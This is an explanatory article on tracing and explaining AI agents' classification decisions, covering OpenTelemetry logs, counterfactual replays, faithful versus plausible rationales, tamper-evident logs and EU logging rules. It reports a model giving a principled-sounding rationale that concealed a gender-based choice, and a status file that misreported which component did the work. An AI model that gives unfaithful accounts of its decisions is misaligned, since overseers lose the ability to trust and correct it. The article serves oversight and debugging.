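# Explaining an AI Agent's Classification Decisions: Execution Logs and Structured Reasoning Traces

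## A wrong label and a log that does not say why

Explaining an AI agent's classification decision means saying why the agent put an item in one class and not another. Such agents sort emails, security alerts, grant applications and records. When an agent misclassifies an item, someone has to work out what happened, usually from what the system recorded at the time. Ordinary logs record actions, such as sending a call, receiving a result or moving a file, but by default nothing records the language model's reason for preferring one class.

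A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the single steps:

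P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The prompt contains the instructions, the names of the classes and the item, and the model outputs a label, which is the class it assigns to the item. This answer may be only a token or two long. An older mail filter applies a written rule, such as discarding mail from senders on a blocklist, and anyone can read the rule afterwards. A language model computes its label from billions of numbers set during training, and printing them all would not give a support manager a usable reason for the label.

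Chance can also affect the label. Software often samples tokens according to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.4 comes out about four times in ten. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs and different explanations for an identical input on different runs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, a program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a single prediction as y = f(x) and an agent's run as a sequence of states, actions and observations, (s₀, a₀,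 o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …). A classification inside such a run can depend on anything that came before it. If an agent looks up a sender in the customer database and finds no match, that result is part of the input when the model chooses a label, so a faulty search can lead to a wrong label.

An unattended agent runs this loop and acts on its decisions without a person reviewing them as it makes them. Most agents do not seem to work this way yet. In a sample of about a million tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. (A Claude model made these ratings from single calls, without information about any later review by customers.) Sorting mail is relatively autonomous, though. Calls that monitored email and alerted operators to urgent messages averaged 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy and only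 1.7 for risk.

The low risk score is reasonable for a single message, because a clerk who knows an email was wrongly archived can quickly move it back. But an unattended system acts on a wrong label long before anyone learns of the error.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. More than 4,000 unit tests and 827 automatic checks kept passing through most of them, and in roughly 70% of cases a person discovered the fault by reading the output and finding it odd. The figures can't establish how common silent failure is, because they come from one system, its operators coded the incidents themselves, and the collection included only incidents with a silent phase. They do suggest that silent failures tend to end when somebody reads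 the output, and a wrongly archived email gives the staff nothing to read.

### An email in the wrong folder

Take an invented example. A company runs an agent that sorts customer emails overnight into billing, technical, legal or spam. It archives the spam and forwards everything else to the right team. One night a message arrives from a free email address. The writer disputes a charge of $240, has complained twice without getting an answer, and threatens legal action unless the money comes back within 14 days. The agent labels the message spam and archives it. Here is the log entry:

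```
time        2026-09-14 02:17:43
model       mail-sorter-2
message_id  msg-48211
label       spam
tool_call   archive(msg-48211)
status      success
```

The log is accurate. The agent did assign that label at that time, and "success" means only that the archive tool ran without an error. No part of the system checked whether the message belonged in the archive.

Other kinds of agent also leave logs that look normal when something has gone wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return a well-formed response with status code 200, which web services use for "OK", but with a wrong number inside it. In the test runs of *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for systems of several cooperating agents, about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the run finished with a reasonable-looking answer and no error appeared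 anywhere. (The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both well behind today's, so the percentage may have changed.) In one of Wu's incidents, a weekly job fell back on a simple text filter when its model call failed, but its status file still said that the model had done the work, because the code wrote that line unconditionally.

### What "why" asks

The support manager who finds the email two weeks later will ask why the agent archived it. That question combines several, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

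She may want to know what text the model received. A program may have cut the message off after the first few lines, before the customer named the charge, or the prompt may have also contained a database search result, "no customer with this address". In either case, the model may have made a sensible choice from bad input, and studying the model won't reveal the fault.

Or she may want to know which part of that text changed the label. Would the agent have chosen differently if the message had come from a company address, or if it had not contained the threat? This question about influence has a definite answer even when the model has given no reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patient profiles that differ only in age. A model finds heart disease in one and not in the other, so age made the difference, whatever the model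 wrote about the case.

The manager can know which part of the email influenced the model without knowing the rule or reason it followed. Suppose the free email address tipped the decision. The model might treat all mail from free addresses as spam, or only if it also asks for money, or only if the address is not in the customer database. All three rules fit this email, but the manager has to worry about the next hundred, some of which the rules would label differently.

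Finally, the instructions may have been at fault. If they contained the line "treat demands for money from unknown senders as spam", the model followed them, and the person who wrote the line should change it. If they defined the four classes clearly and the model did not apply the definitions, rewording may not help. Judging the instructions requires knowing, from outside the system, what the company wanted done with such a message, and the company may never have decided. For example, an email that disputes a charge and threatens a lawsuit fits both billing and legal. The company should have specified which class takes priority, though spam would be wrong either way.

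Influence is easy to confuse with justification. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' runs, distinguishes between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. It gives the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without being evidence for it. Similarly, the free email address may well have produced the label, but it is not evidence that a complaint about $240 is junk.

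The log entry answers none of the manager's questions. It records what the agent did, when, and with which model. For the text that the model received, it gives only a message identifier, which is useful only if the mailbox still holds the message and somebody kept the instructions that applied that night. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies of agent logs, likewise does not count identifiers, timestamps and a status as a record of inputs and results unless the content is there too. The entry contains nothing about what influenced the model, the model's rule, or the quality of the instructions.

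### Places where a reason might be

A fuller system would store more than six lines. The terms for what it might store overlap in everyday use, so it helps to define them using the email as an example.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The time-ordered record of what a system did: calls, inputs, outputs, errors and durations | The entry for msg-48211 and its neighbours from the same night |
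| Reasoning text, or chain of thought | What a model writes before its answer | "Unknown sender. Wants money, sets a deadline, mentions court. Could be legal, but looks like a scam." |
| Rationale | The reason a model states as part of its answer | "Spam: uses threats and a deadline to extract money, a common pattern in payment scams." |
| Structured reasoning trace | A record for each decision that stores reasoning text or a rationale in fixed fields and ties it to the execution log | One row with the label, the rationale and the sentence it relies on, under the key msg-48211 |
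| After-the-fact explanation | A reason that someone gets by asking a model about a past decision | The manager pastes in the email two weeks later and asks why it went to spam |

The last row can mislead because the model that answers the manager has no memory of the night of 14 September. It receives the email, the label and her question, and generates the most probable continuation, much as a new employee might guess at a predecessor's motives from the file. The same wording could come from the original model, a newer version or a competitor's product.

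The rationale at least dates from the decision and may well tell her more, but it is a different kind of evidence from the line that shows the archive call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's record by origin. The software that runs the agent emits some, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent itself declares the rest. They rank the declared links as the weakest. They treat reasoning text as another output of the model, not as an observation of the computation that chose the label.

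A log can sometimes show that a declared reason is wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), which is about agents that answer questions from databases, gives the example of a rationale that describes leaving out trial accounts when the logged query includes them. In the email case, the log has no query between the input text and the output "spam", so it contains nothing that could contradict a rationale about scam patterns.

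### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the sender's address alone determined the email's label. The same words sent from a company address would have gone to the legal team, and a polite question about an invoice sent from the free address would have gone to spam. The rationale about threats and deadlines would then be false, though plausible, because payment scams do use both and an experienced clerk might give the same reason. Finding out whether the address was decisive would require re-running the decision with one thing changed. If it was, "The sender uses a free email address" would be a faithful explanation, and the most useful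 one for the manager, even though it is a bad reason for the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can get an item wrong and still give a faithful account of how it did so.

If she relies on the plausible explanation, she will fix the wrong thing. She adds a line to the instructions saying that threats of legal action are not spam, and thinks she has solved the problem. The next night, the agent archives a polite invoice query from another sender who also uses a free email address.

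Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a more serious case, in which a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". They also hold that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

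An explanation can help people work better without reflecting how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's decision process.

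Mayne and colleagues report a real case of the same type as the invented email. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight on and gave as its reason that, with the numbers equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Many people would accept that principle. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

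Researchers disagree about whether models can introspect. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that real introspection is unlikely, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to any information about that process. Mayne and colleagues think that models do have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks, based on how well their explanations help to predict further decisions. Under either view, a rationale can be right about one email and wrong about the next. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that a strictly faithful explanation would ever be found, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and even kind of input. A company might then learn that its agent's rationales are fairly reliable for technical questions and poor for complaints from free email addresses.

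## What execution logs contain and what a re-run can recover

An engineer who investigates the archived email has to start with whatever the agent's software recorded that night. The six-line entry contains much less than many current monitoring tools record. Many of these tools share a format, so we can describe fairly exactly what a good log contains and what it still lacks. If the log contains enough detail, the engineer can re-run the decision with one thing changed and find out what affected the label, without asking the model to explain its decision.

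### Spans and traces

The shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common way to report what they do. Its basic record, the span, contains one operation's name, its start and end times, whether it failed, and a list of named values called attributes. One span might cover a database search, and another the model call that follows it.

Each span has its own identifier and also carries a trace identifier, which it shares with every other span from the same run. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the documentation for a service that sits between applications and model providers, gives the lengths as 32 hexadecimal characters for a trace and 16 for a span. A span also names its parent, the operation that started it. From these links, software can rebuild a run as a tree even when its parts ran on different machines. For the email, the tree might look like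 this:

```
trace 7f3a…                          start      duration
invoke_agent mail-sorter             02:17:39   4.2 s
   execute_tool customer_lookup      02:17:39   0.3 s
   chat mail-sorter-2                02:17:40   2.9 s
   execute_tool archive              02:17:43   0.1 s
```

The engineer now knows that the agent searched the customer database before it chose a label, which the original entry did not show. The engineer still does not know what the search returned.

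### What the log leaves out by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the names of the attributes recorded for a language model call and how strongly each one is expected. Only the kind of operation and the provider are always required. Most other attributes are recommended, and the text of the input and output is opt-in.

| Part of the run | Standard fields | Only on request |
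|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, temperature and similar settings, token counts, why the output stopped | Instructions, messages sent to the model, the model's output, descriptions of the tools it could use |
| Tool call | Tool name, tool type, call identifier, type of error | Arguments and result |
| Document search | Data source, type of error | Search text and documents found |

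By default, then, a log that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions doesn't contain the email, the instructions or the search result. The project leaves them out because the text is often large, storage costs money, prompts tend to contain personal data, and the people who monitor a system's performance may not be people who should read its customers' email. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access rules and putting only a reference on the span.

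The default fields can still settle some questions without anyone reading the email. The manager wondered whether a program had cut the message off before the model received it. If the instructions and the full email total about 900 tokens but the span records only 410 input tokens, some of the text was lost before it reached the model. The two model fields record the name the company requested and the name of the model that responded. These can differ because a company may request a model by a general name and the provider may answer with a dated version (OpenTelemetry's examples are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"). Anyone who wants to repeat the decision needs the dated name.

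A log can be incomplete even with content recording switched on. The conventions allow the recording software to truncate long messages. Under them, a record of retrieved documents should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so a log can meet the conventions without including the text that the model received. If someone has edited document 123 since September, the identifier leads to the wrong version.

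Products differ in what they record by default. OpenClaw, an agent product, leaves prompts, responses, and tool inputs and outputs out of its spans by default. Anthropic's kit for building agents exports no telemetry until a developer enables it. Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, redacts prompts and tool arguments unless the user sets two further options, while its desktop agent, Cowork, includes full details automatically. Cloudflare's service exports prompts and completions along with token counts. A developer can easily turn on tracing without noticing that it omits content. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that one line of code is enough to start recording a Python program's calls to OpenAI's models, but that prompts and answers are left out until the developer explicitly enables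 them.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026, where their status was "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Companies have adopted them anyway, but a program that reads these logs today may need changes once the names are final.

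None of the standard fields records why the agent made a decision. The closest is a separate part of OpenTelemetry's message format for reasoning text returned by the model. Recording this text is opt-in, and the part stays empty if the model returns none.

### Recording from inside and outside the agent

Somebody has to write the code that produces these records. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that does it without changes to the agent's own code. When the program starts, the package goes through the agent's public methods, which are the named operations that other code can ask it to perform, and replaces each one with a wrapper. From then on, every call takes this route:

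1. The wrapper creates a trace and a span identifier, or passes on the ones it received.
2. It writes a "start" record with the method's name and a summary of the arguments, and notes the time.
3. It runs the original method.
4. It searches the result for a marked-off passage of reasoning. If it finds one, it writes the passage to a separate record and removes it from the answer.
5. It writes a "complete" record with the duration and a summary of the result, and hands the answer back.
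6. If the method fails, it writes an "error" record instead and lets the error continue as it would have done without the wrapper.

The start, complete and error records are what the paper calls operational. The reasoning passages are cognitive records. A third kind, contextual, covers traffic with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file access. For these the package relies on OpenTelemetry's existing tools, which patch common Python libraries so that each query produces a span. All three kinds share an envelope with a time, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an engineer can line them up. For the email, they might read:

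```
operational   start      sort_message(1 message, 2,314 characters)
contextual    database   query on table "customers", 0 rows
cognitive     thought    "Unknown sender. Wants money, sets a deadline…"
operational   complete   sort_message -> "spam", 3.4 s
```

This is clearly better than the tree of spans, because the engineer can see that the database search found nobody. But the name "cognitive" overstates what the third line records. The package searches the model's output for markers, tags or named fields and copies the reasoning text it finds, so the record is only as reliable as that text. If an agent outputs only a label, there is no cognitive record.

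AgentTrace also may not save enough for a re-run. Its wrapper keeps summaries of arguments and results. One passage in the paper includes raw prompts and completions in the cognitive data, but another lists only excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections, along with the model and token counts.

AlSayyad and colleagues say that their records enable fine-grained debugging and reliable failure attribution, which means finding the step that caused a failure. They report no experiment on either, such as a comparison of engineers with and without the package, though it is reasonable to expect that these four lines would help someone find a fault sooner. They also describe the overhead as low but report no measurement of it.

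A wrapper records only what passes through it. If the agent runs a shell command that starts another program, that program's actions may be missing from the agent's log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead records from outside the agent, using eBPF, a facility that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. One program reads the traffic between agent and model at the point where the encryption library handles it unencrypted. Another records which processes start, which files they open and where they connect. On three programming tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without, Claude Code took an average of 2.9% longer with the tool.

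For a misfiled email, the attraction of this approach is that it captures the prompt as it actually left the machine, after every template and truncation. The links it draws between model output and later actions need more caution. AgentSight connects a response to an action when the action comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants, follows within a fraction of a second, or repeats a file name or command from the response. Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". They are good clues, but two events can be close in time and share a file name without one having caused the other. (The tool then gives the combined record to a second model to interpret, and that interpretation is one more after-the-fact explanation.)

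### From a list of events to a graph

A chronological list of events doesn't show which earlier events influenced which later ones. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues propose storing a run as a provenance graph with two kinds of node. Evidence units are pieces of content: the email, the instructions, a tool's output, a retrieved document, a claim in the model's output, or the final answer. Execution units are events, such as a search, a model call or an archive action. The graph uses different types of edge for "this text derives from that text" and "this step came after that step".

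Evidence tracing is a second, smaller graph derived from this one. It keeps the edges that bear on whether a claim is justified (support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation of content) and drops the causal and procedural ones. A reviewer could use it to check whether anything in the run supports the label, but couldn't rebuild the run from it, because different runs can end with the same pattern of support.

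In the email run, the customer search returned "no customer with this address". The software placed this result in the prompt, where it may well have made the model more likely to choose spam, so the full graph has an edge from the search result to the label. That edge does not mean the result supports the label, because many real customers write from a private address that the company has never recorded, and a customer disputing a $240 charge might do the same.

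Wang and colleagues cover cases where nobody has judged whether a piece of evidence supports or invalidates a claim. If content flowed from the evidence to the claim and the graph has no support or invalidation edge between them, evidence tracing adds a "candidate" link, which means that the content possibly contributed. In practice, a log by itself will produce mostly candidate links, because everything in the prompt could have influenced the label, including the customer's name and the date, and the log doesn't record which parts did. Finding that out requires an experiment, while someone who knows the customers has to judge whether the evidence supports the label.

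### Running the decision again

In a replay experiment, the engineer sends the recorded input to the same model again, first unchanged and then with one thing altered. Most logs don't contain enough information to do this.

| What a replay needs | How it gets lost |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt: instructions, messages and tool descriptions, in order | The default log omits it, or the software truncated it |
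| The text of any retrieved documents | The log holds only identifiers, and the documents have changed |
| The tool outputs as the model received them | The log holds only the tool's name and status |
| The model version that answered | The log holds only the general name, or the provider has retired the version |
| The settings: temperature, other sampling settings, output limit, seed | The conventions only recommend most of them, so the software may omit them |

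The engineer should feed the recorded tool outputs into the replay. If the replay calls the live customer database, it gets current data, and the writer may have become a known customer since September. The replay also shouldn't be able to archive or forward anything.

Suppose the company kept everything in the table. The engineer runs the unchanged input 20 times and gets "spam" 17 times and "legal" 3 times, so the wrong label was not a rare result. (If "spam" had come up only once, the engineer would tell the manager that the agent usually labels this email correctly and that the error that night was a rare one.) The engineer then removes only the sender's address and runs the input another 20 times. This time "spam" comes up twice.

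The share falls from 85% to 10%, a difference of 75 percentage points. With only twenty runs on each side, some of that could be luck. The usual rough formula for a 95% confidence interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With p₁ = 0.85, p₂ = 0.10 and n = 20, this gives 0.75 ± 0.20, or about 55 to 95 points. The formula overstates the precision for samples this small. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for shares close to 0 or 1, gives about 46 to 87 points. Both ranges are far from zero, so the engineer has established that the address affected the label for this model, prompt and settings, without using any explanation from the model.

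The repetitions are necessary because a single "legal" result after removing the address would prove little. The unchanged email also gets a label other than "spam" in three of twenty runs. If the label is the first token of the answer and the provider reveals token probabilities, one call gives the probability of "spam" directly. This doesn't work for a model that writes reasoning text first, because the probability then depends on what the model happened to write.

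The result also depends on how the engineer changes the email. An email with no sender is unusual, and the model may react to that. Replacing the free address with a company address gives a more natural comparison, but it tests the effect of switching addresses rather than removing one. In this replay, the recorded search result stayed in the prompt, so the twenty altered runs measured only the direct effect of the address on the model. To include its indirect effect through the search, the engineer would also have to rerun the search.

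The same method can test the instructions. If deleting the line about demands for money from unknown senders reduces the "spam" label to one run in twenty, the manager knows which line to rewrite.

### Causes that work together

Section by section, a prompt contains many things that might matter, and they don't have to act separately. Changing the address can't tell the manager's three possible rules about free addresses apart, since all of them predict that "spam" will become rare. Only one of them depends on the customer database, so the engineer also replaces the search result with "customer since 2021", alone and in combination with the first change:

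| | Search result: "no customer" | Search result: "customer since 2021" |
|---|---|---|
| Free address present | 17 of 20 spam | 3 of 20 spam |
| Address removed | 2 of 20 spam | 1 of 20 spam |

Taken separately, the address accounts for 75 points and the search result for 70. These add up to 145 points, more than the total drop of 80 from the first cell to the last, because the model usually outputs "spam" only when both conditions are met. Removing either one is usually enough to prevent that label. The results fit the rule that depends on the database and are evidence against the two that don't use it.

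The opposite pattern is more misleading. If either condition alone were enough, removing only the address or changing only the search result would leave "spam" at about 17. An engineer who tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither condition mattered, because the effect would appear only with both changes together.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 versions of one email, and running each version twenty times takes 20,480 calls. The engineer therefore tests only the few changes that seem likely to matter, so a replay can confirm a suspected cause but can't rule out others. Even the simple comparison took 40 calls. A company can make that many calls for a complaint that a customer has pursued, but probably not for each of the thousand messages that arrive in a night. In a longer agent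 run, changing one step may change every later step, so each repetition has to rerun everything after the change.

### Why the same input gives different labels

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation that comes from sampling, because the software then always takes the most probable token. Runs can still differ, though in principle they should not. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil et al., 2024) tested this with five models on eight common tasks, ten runs each. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15% from run to run, and none of the models gave repeatable accuracy on all the tasks. The tasks had short final answers, so they are closer to classification than essay writing is.

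In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause of a model giving different outputs for the same input. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The label on an email can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

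In one test, researchers asked a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary one.

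With a server like that, an engineer who has the full record could reproduce the archived email's label exactly, provided the company was using the repeatable version that night. OpenTelemetry describes the seed setting more modestly, saying only that requests with the same seed are more likely to return the same result. Even with a repeatable server, the engineer would still need several runs. If removing the address changed the label from "spam" to "legal", that result would be certain for that exact wording, but in a borderline case a change as trivial as an extra space might have the same effect. The engineer would therefore have to vary the wording slightly between runs instead of repeating the same call.

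### When the material is gone

Providers retire hosted models, and after that nobody outside the company can run them. Running the email through a newer version shows how that version treats it, which is useful for deciding what to do next but is not evidence of what happened in September. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights (the numbers that training produced) and the software that ran them.

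Operators also have good reasons to delete logged content. The email contains a name, an address and a complaint, and the customer may have the right to have the company delete them. Another reason is cost. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, calls the telemetry of programming agents a "wall of text" that is expensive to store. But these faults can stay hidden for longer than a short retention period. In the personal-assistant system that Wu described, the slowest failure took 60 days to surface. If the operators had kept prompts for only 30 days, they would have discovered that fault a month after losing the prompts needed to replay its beginning.

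If the company stores the content separately from the spans, as OpenTelemetry recommends for busy systems, it can keep the small fields for a long time and the prompts for a shorter time, with an exception for disputed messages. It can also delete one customer's email without losing the rest of the trace, although it can then no longer replay that message.

### Hash-chained logs

The customer with the $240 charge has threatened to go to court. If that happens, the customer may ask how anyone knows the company didn't alter the log beforehand. An ordinary file doesn't prevent this, because the system's administrator can change "spam" to "legal" and save it.

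A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chained log, the software computes each record's fingerprint from the record together with the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

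If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Removing a record from the middle also breaks the chain. An administrator could hide either change by recomputing the fingerprints from that point on, which takes moments, so the scheme works only if somebody outside the administrator's reach holds a recent fingerprint. The company might send one to an auditor every hour. It then couldn't change anything older than an hour without producing a chain that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

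This proves that the log has not changed since the auditor received the fingerprint, but it can't prove that every event was logged. An unrecorded action leaves no gap in the chain, because the software chains together only the records it receives. Such omissions can happen without bad intent. AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that a failure to log never stops the agent. This is sensible for an email service, but it means that the agent can keep sorting mail without recording anything. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of runs to save money. Records can also disappear from the end of the log if the auditor has not yet received a fingerprint that covers them.

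The chain also doesn't protect against a record that was false from the start. In one of Wu's incidents, a status file recorded a text filter's work as the model's, and the chain would have preserved that error.

Finding omissions in a log requires a second source to compare it with. If the mail server recorded 1,204 messages that night and the agent's log has 1,198 labels, six decisions are missing. Sequence numbers also help. Each event that Niemi describes has one, so a jump from 41 to 43 suggests a missing event. A recorder outside the agent, such as AgentSight, provides another independent record. Few agent systems seem to have these safeguards. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and list the scarcity of reports on tamper-evident traces among the three main gaps they found.

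### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including software that screens job applications, assesses people's creditworthiness or decides whether they are eligible for essential public benefits. The list could well cover an agent that sorts applications for public assistance, but it does not include one that sorts a company's customer mail.

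Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, help the provider monitor it after the sale, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article sets out a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

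Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) and Article 26(6) requires the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep the automatically generated logs that each controls. They must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer that calls a hosted model may control only its own part of the record.

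These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them. According to the *National Law Review*'s report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

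None of the three articles requires a log to record the reason for a decision. They cover events, and even the minimum list for biometric systems includes only what went in, what matched and who checked it. (Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to an explanation.) Outside that list, Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, model versions or settings. How much replay material a company has to keep will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the three purposes. A provider could argue that times, labels and error codes are enough to monitor a system. The unsorted complaint about $240 would count against that argument, since its log had a time, a label and a status of "success".

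## How a model's reasons can be obtained and stored

Replaying the archived email showed that the sender's address and the failed customer search produced the spam label, but explaining that one message took 80 calls. A company that wants a reason on file for every message needs a model to write one. The model can write the reason before the label, right after it, or weeks later in answer to a question. A second model can also try to reconstruct the reason.

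### Before the label or after it

Since each token depends on the text before it, the order of reason and label matters. Let x be the prompt, r the reason and ℓ the label. If the reason comes first, the probability of the whole answer is

P(r, ℓ | x) = P(r | x) · P(ℓ | x, r)

and if the label comes first, it is

P(ℓ, r | x) = P(ℓ | x) · P(r | x, ℓ)

If the model writes its reason before the label, the label depends on the reason. A model that has just written "the customer disputes a specific charge" is more likely to choose the label "billing" than one that hasn't. If the label comes first, the reason can't affect it because it hasn't been written yet. The model then writes a reason for a label it can no longer change. US officials used the label-first order when they had a chatbot screen humanities grants.

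A reason written after the label can't affect it, but the request for a reason can, because the request is part of the prompt. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a basic problem in monitoring agents, because asking for a justification can change the behaviour one wants to observe. A company that adds a request for reasons to its email-sorting prompt should expect some labels to change, and should first test the new prompt on messages that staff have already sorted.

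A reason may be unfaithful whether the model writes it before or after the label. When the reason comes first, the label still depends on x as well as r, and x includes the sender's address. The model can write about threats and deadlines and then output "spam" mainly because of the address. The address may also have influenced what the model wrote without being mentioned. A reason written after the label can't have contributed to the decision, as one written first may have, but it can still be accurate because whatever made "spam" probable is still in the prompt.

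### Reasoning text that customers can't read

Most large commercial models can now write reasoning text before they answer, and many do so by default. The main providers don't let customers read it in full. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer Claude models they have to request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and returns summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement.

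| Provider | Full reasoning text | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Never | On request for newer models | Yes, in a "signature" field |
| OpenAI, hosted models | Never | On request, for models that support it | Yes, by default when OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Google | No | On request, sometimes empty | Always |
| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss | Yes | Depends on the software | Not needed |

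Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic says the change is meant to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for limiting access to its models' reasoning.

The customer can't read the encrypted copy but can send it back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs on his own computer to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. If the email company used a recent Claude model with default settings, its record for msg-48211 would also contain a signature and no reasoning text.

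A summary of the reasoning is better than nothing, but it can also omit the decisive detail. For example, the reasoning text "free address, no customer record, so probably a scam" might be summarized as "judged the message a likely scam", which leaves out both reasons. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't check this without the original text.

The model may return no reasoning summary for a short email. Google warns that simple requests can produce too little reasoning to summarise, and Claude models may skip thinking on them. Summaries have also been missing for no obvious reason. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from August 2025, a user reported a single response with 12 empty summaries. The software should therefore store the number of reasoning tokens next to the summary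 if the provider reports it, as OpenAI and Google do. If the summary is empty but the count is 600, the model produced reasoning that the company never saw, and if the count is zero, it produced none.

A company that follows the providers' advice on classification will often have no reasoning text to store, although the advice is sensible for cost and speed. Google recommends low thinking for classification, and a later Japanese edition of its guide, *Gemini の思考*, recommends minimal or low. OpenAI lists classification among the common uses of the reasoning setting "none", but several of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, do not accept that setting.

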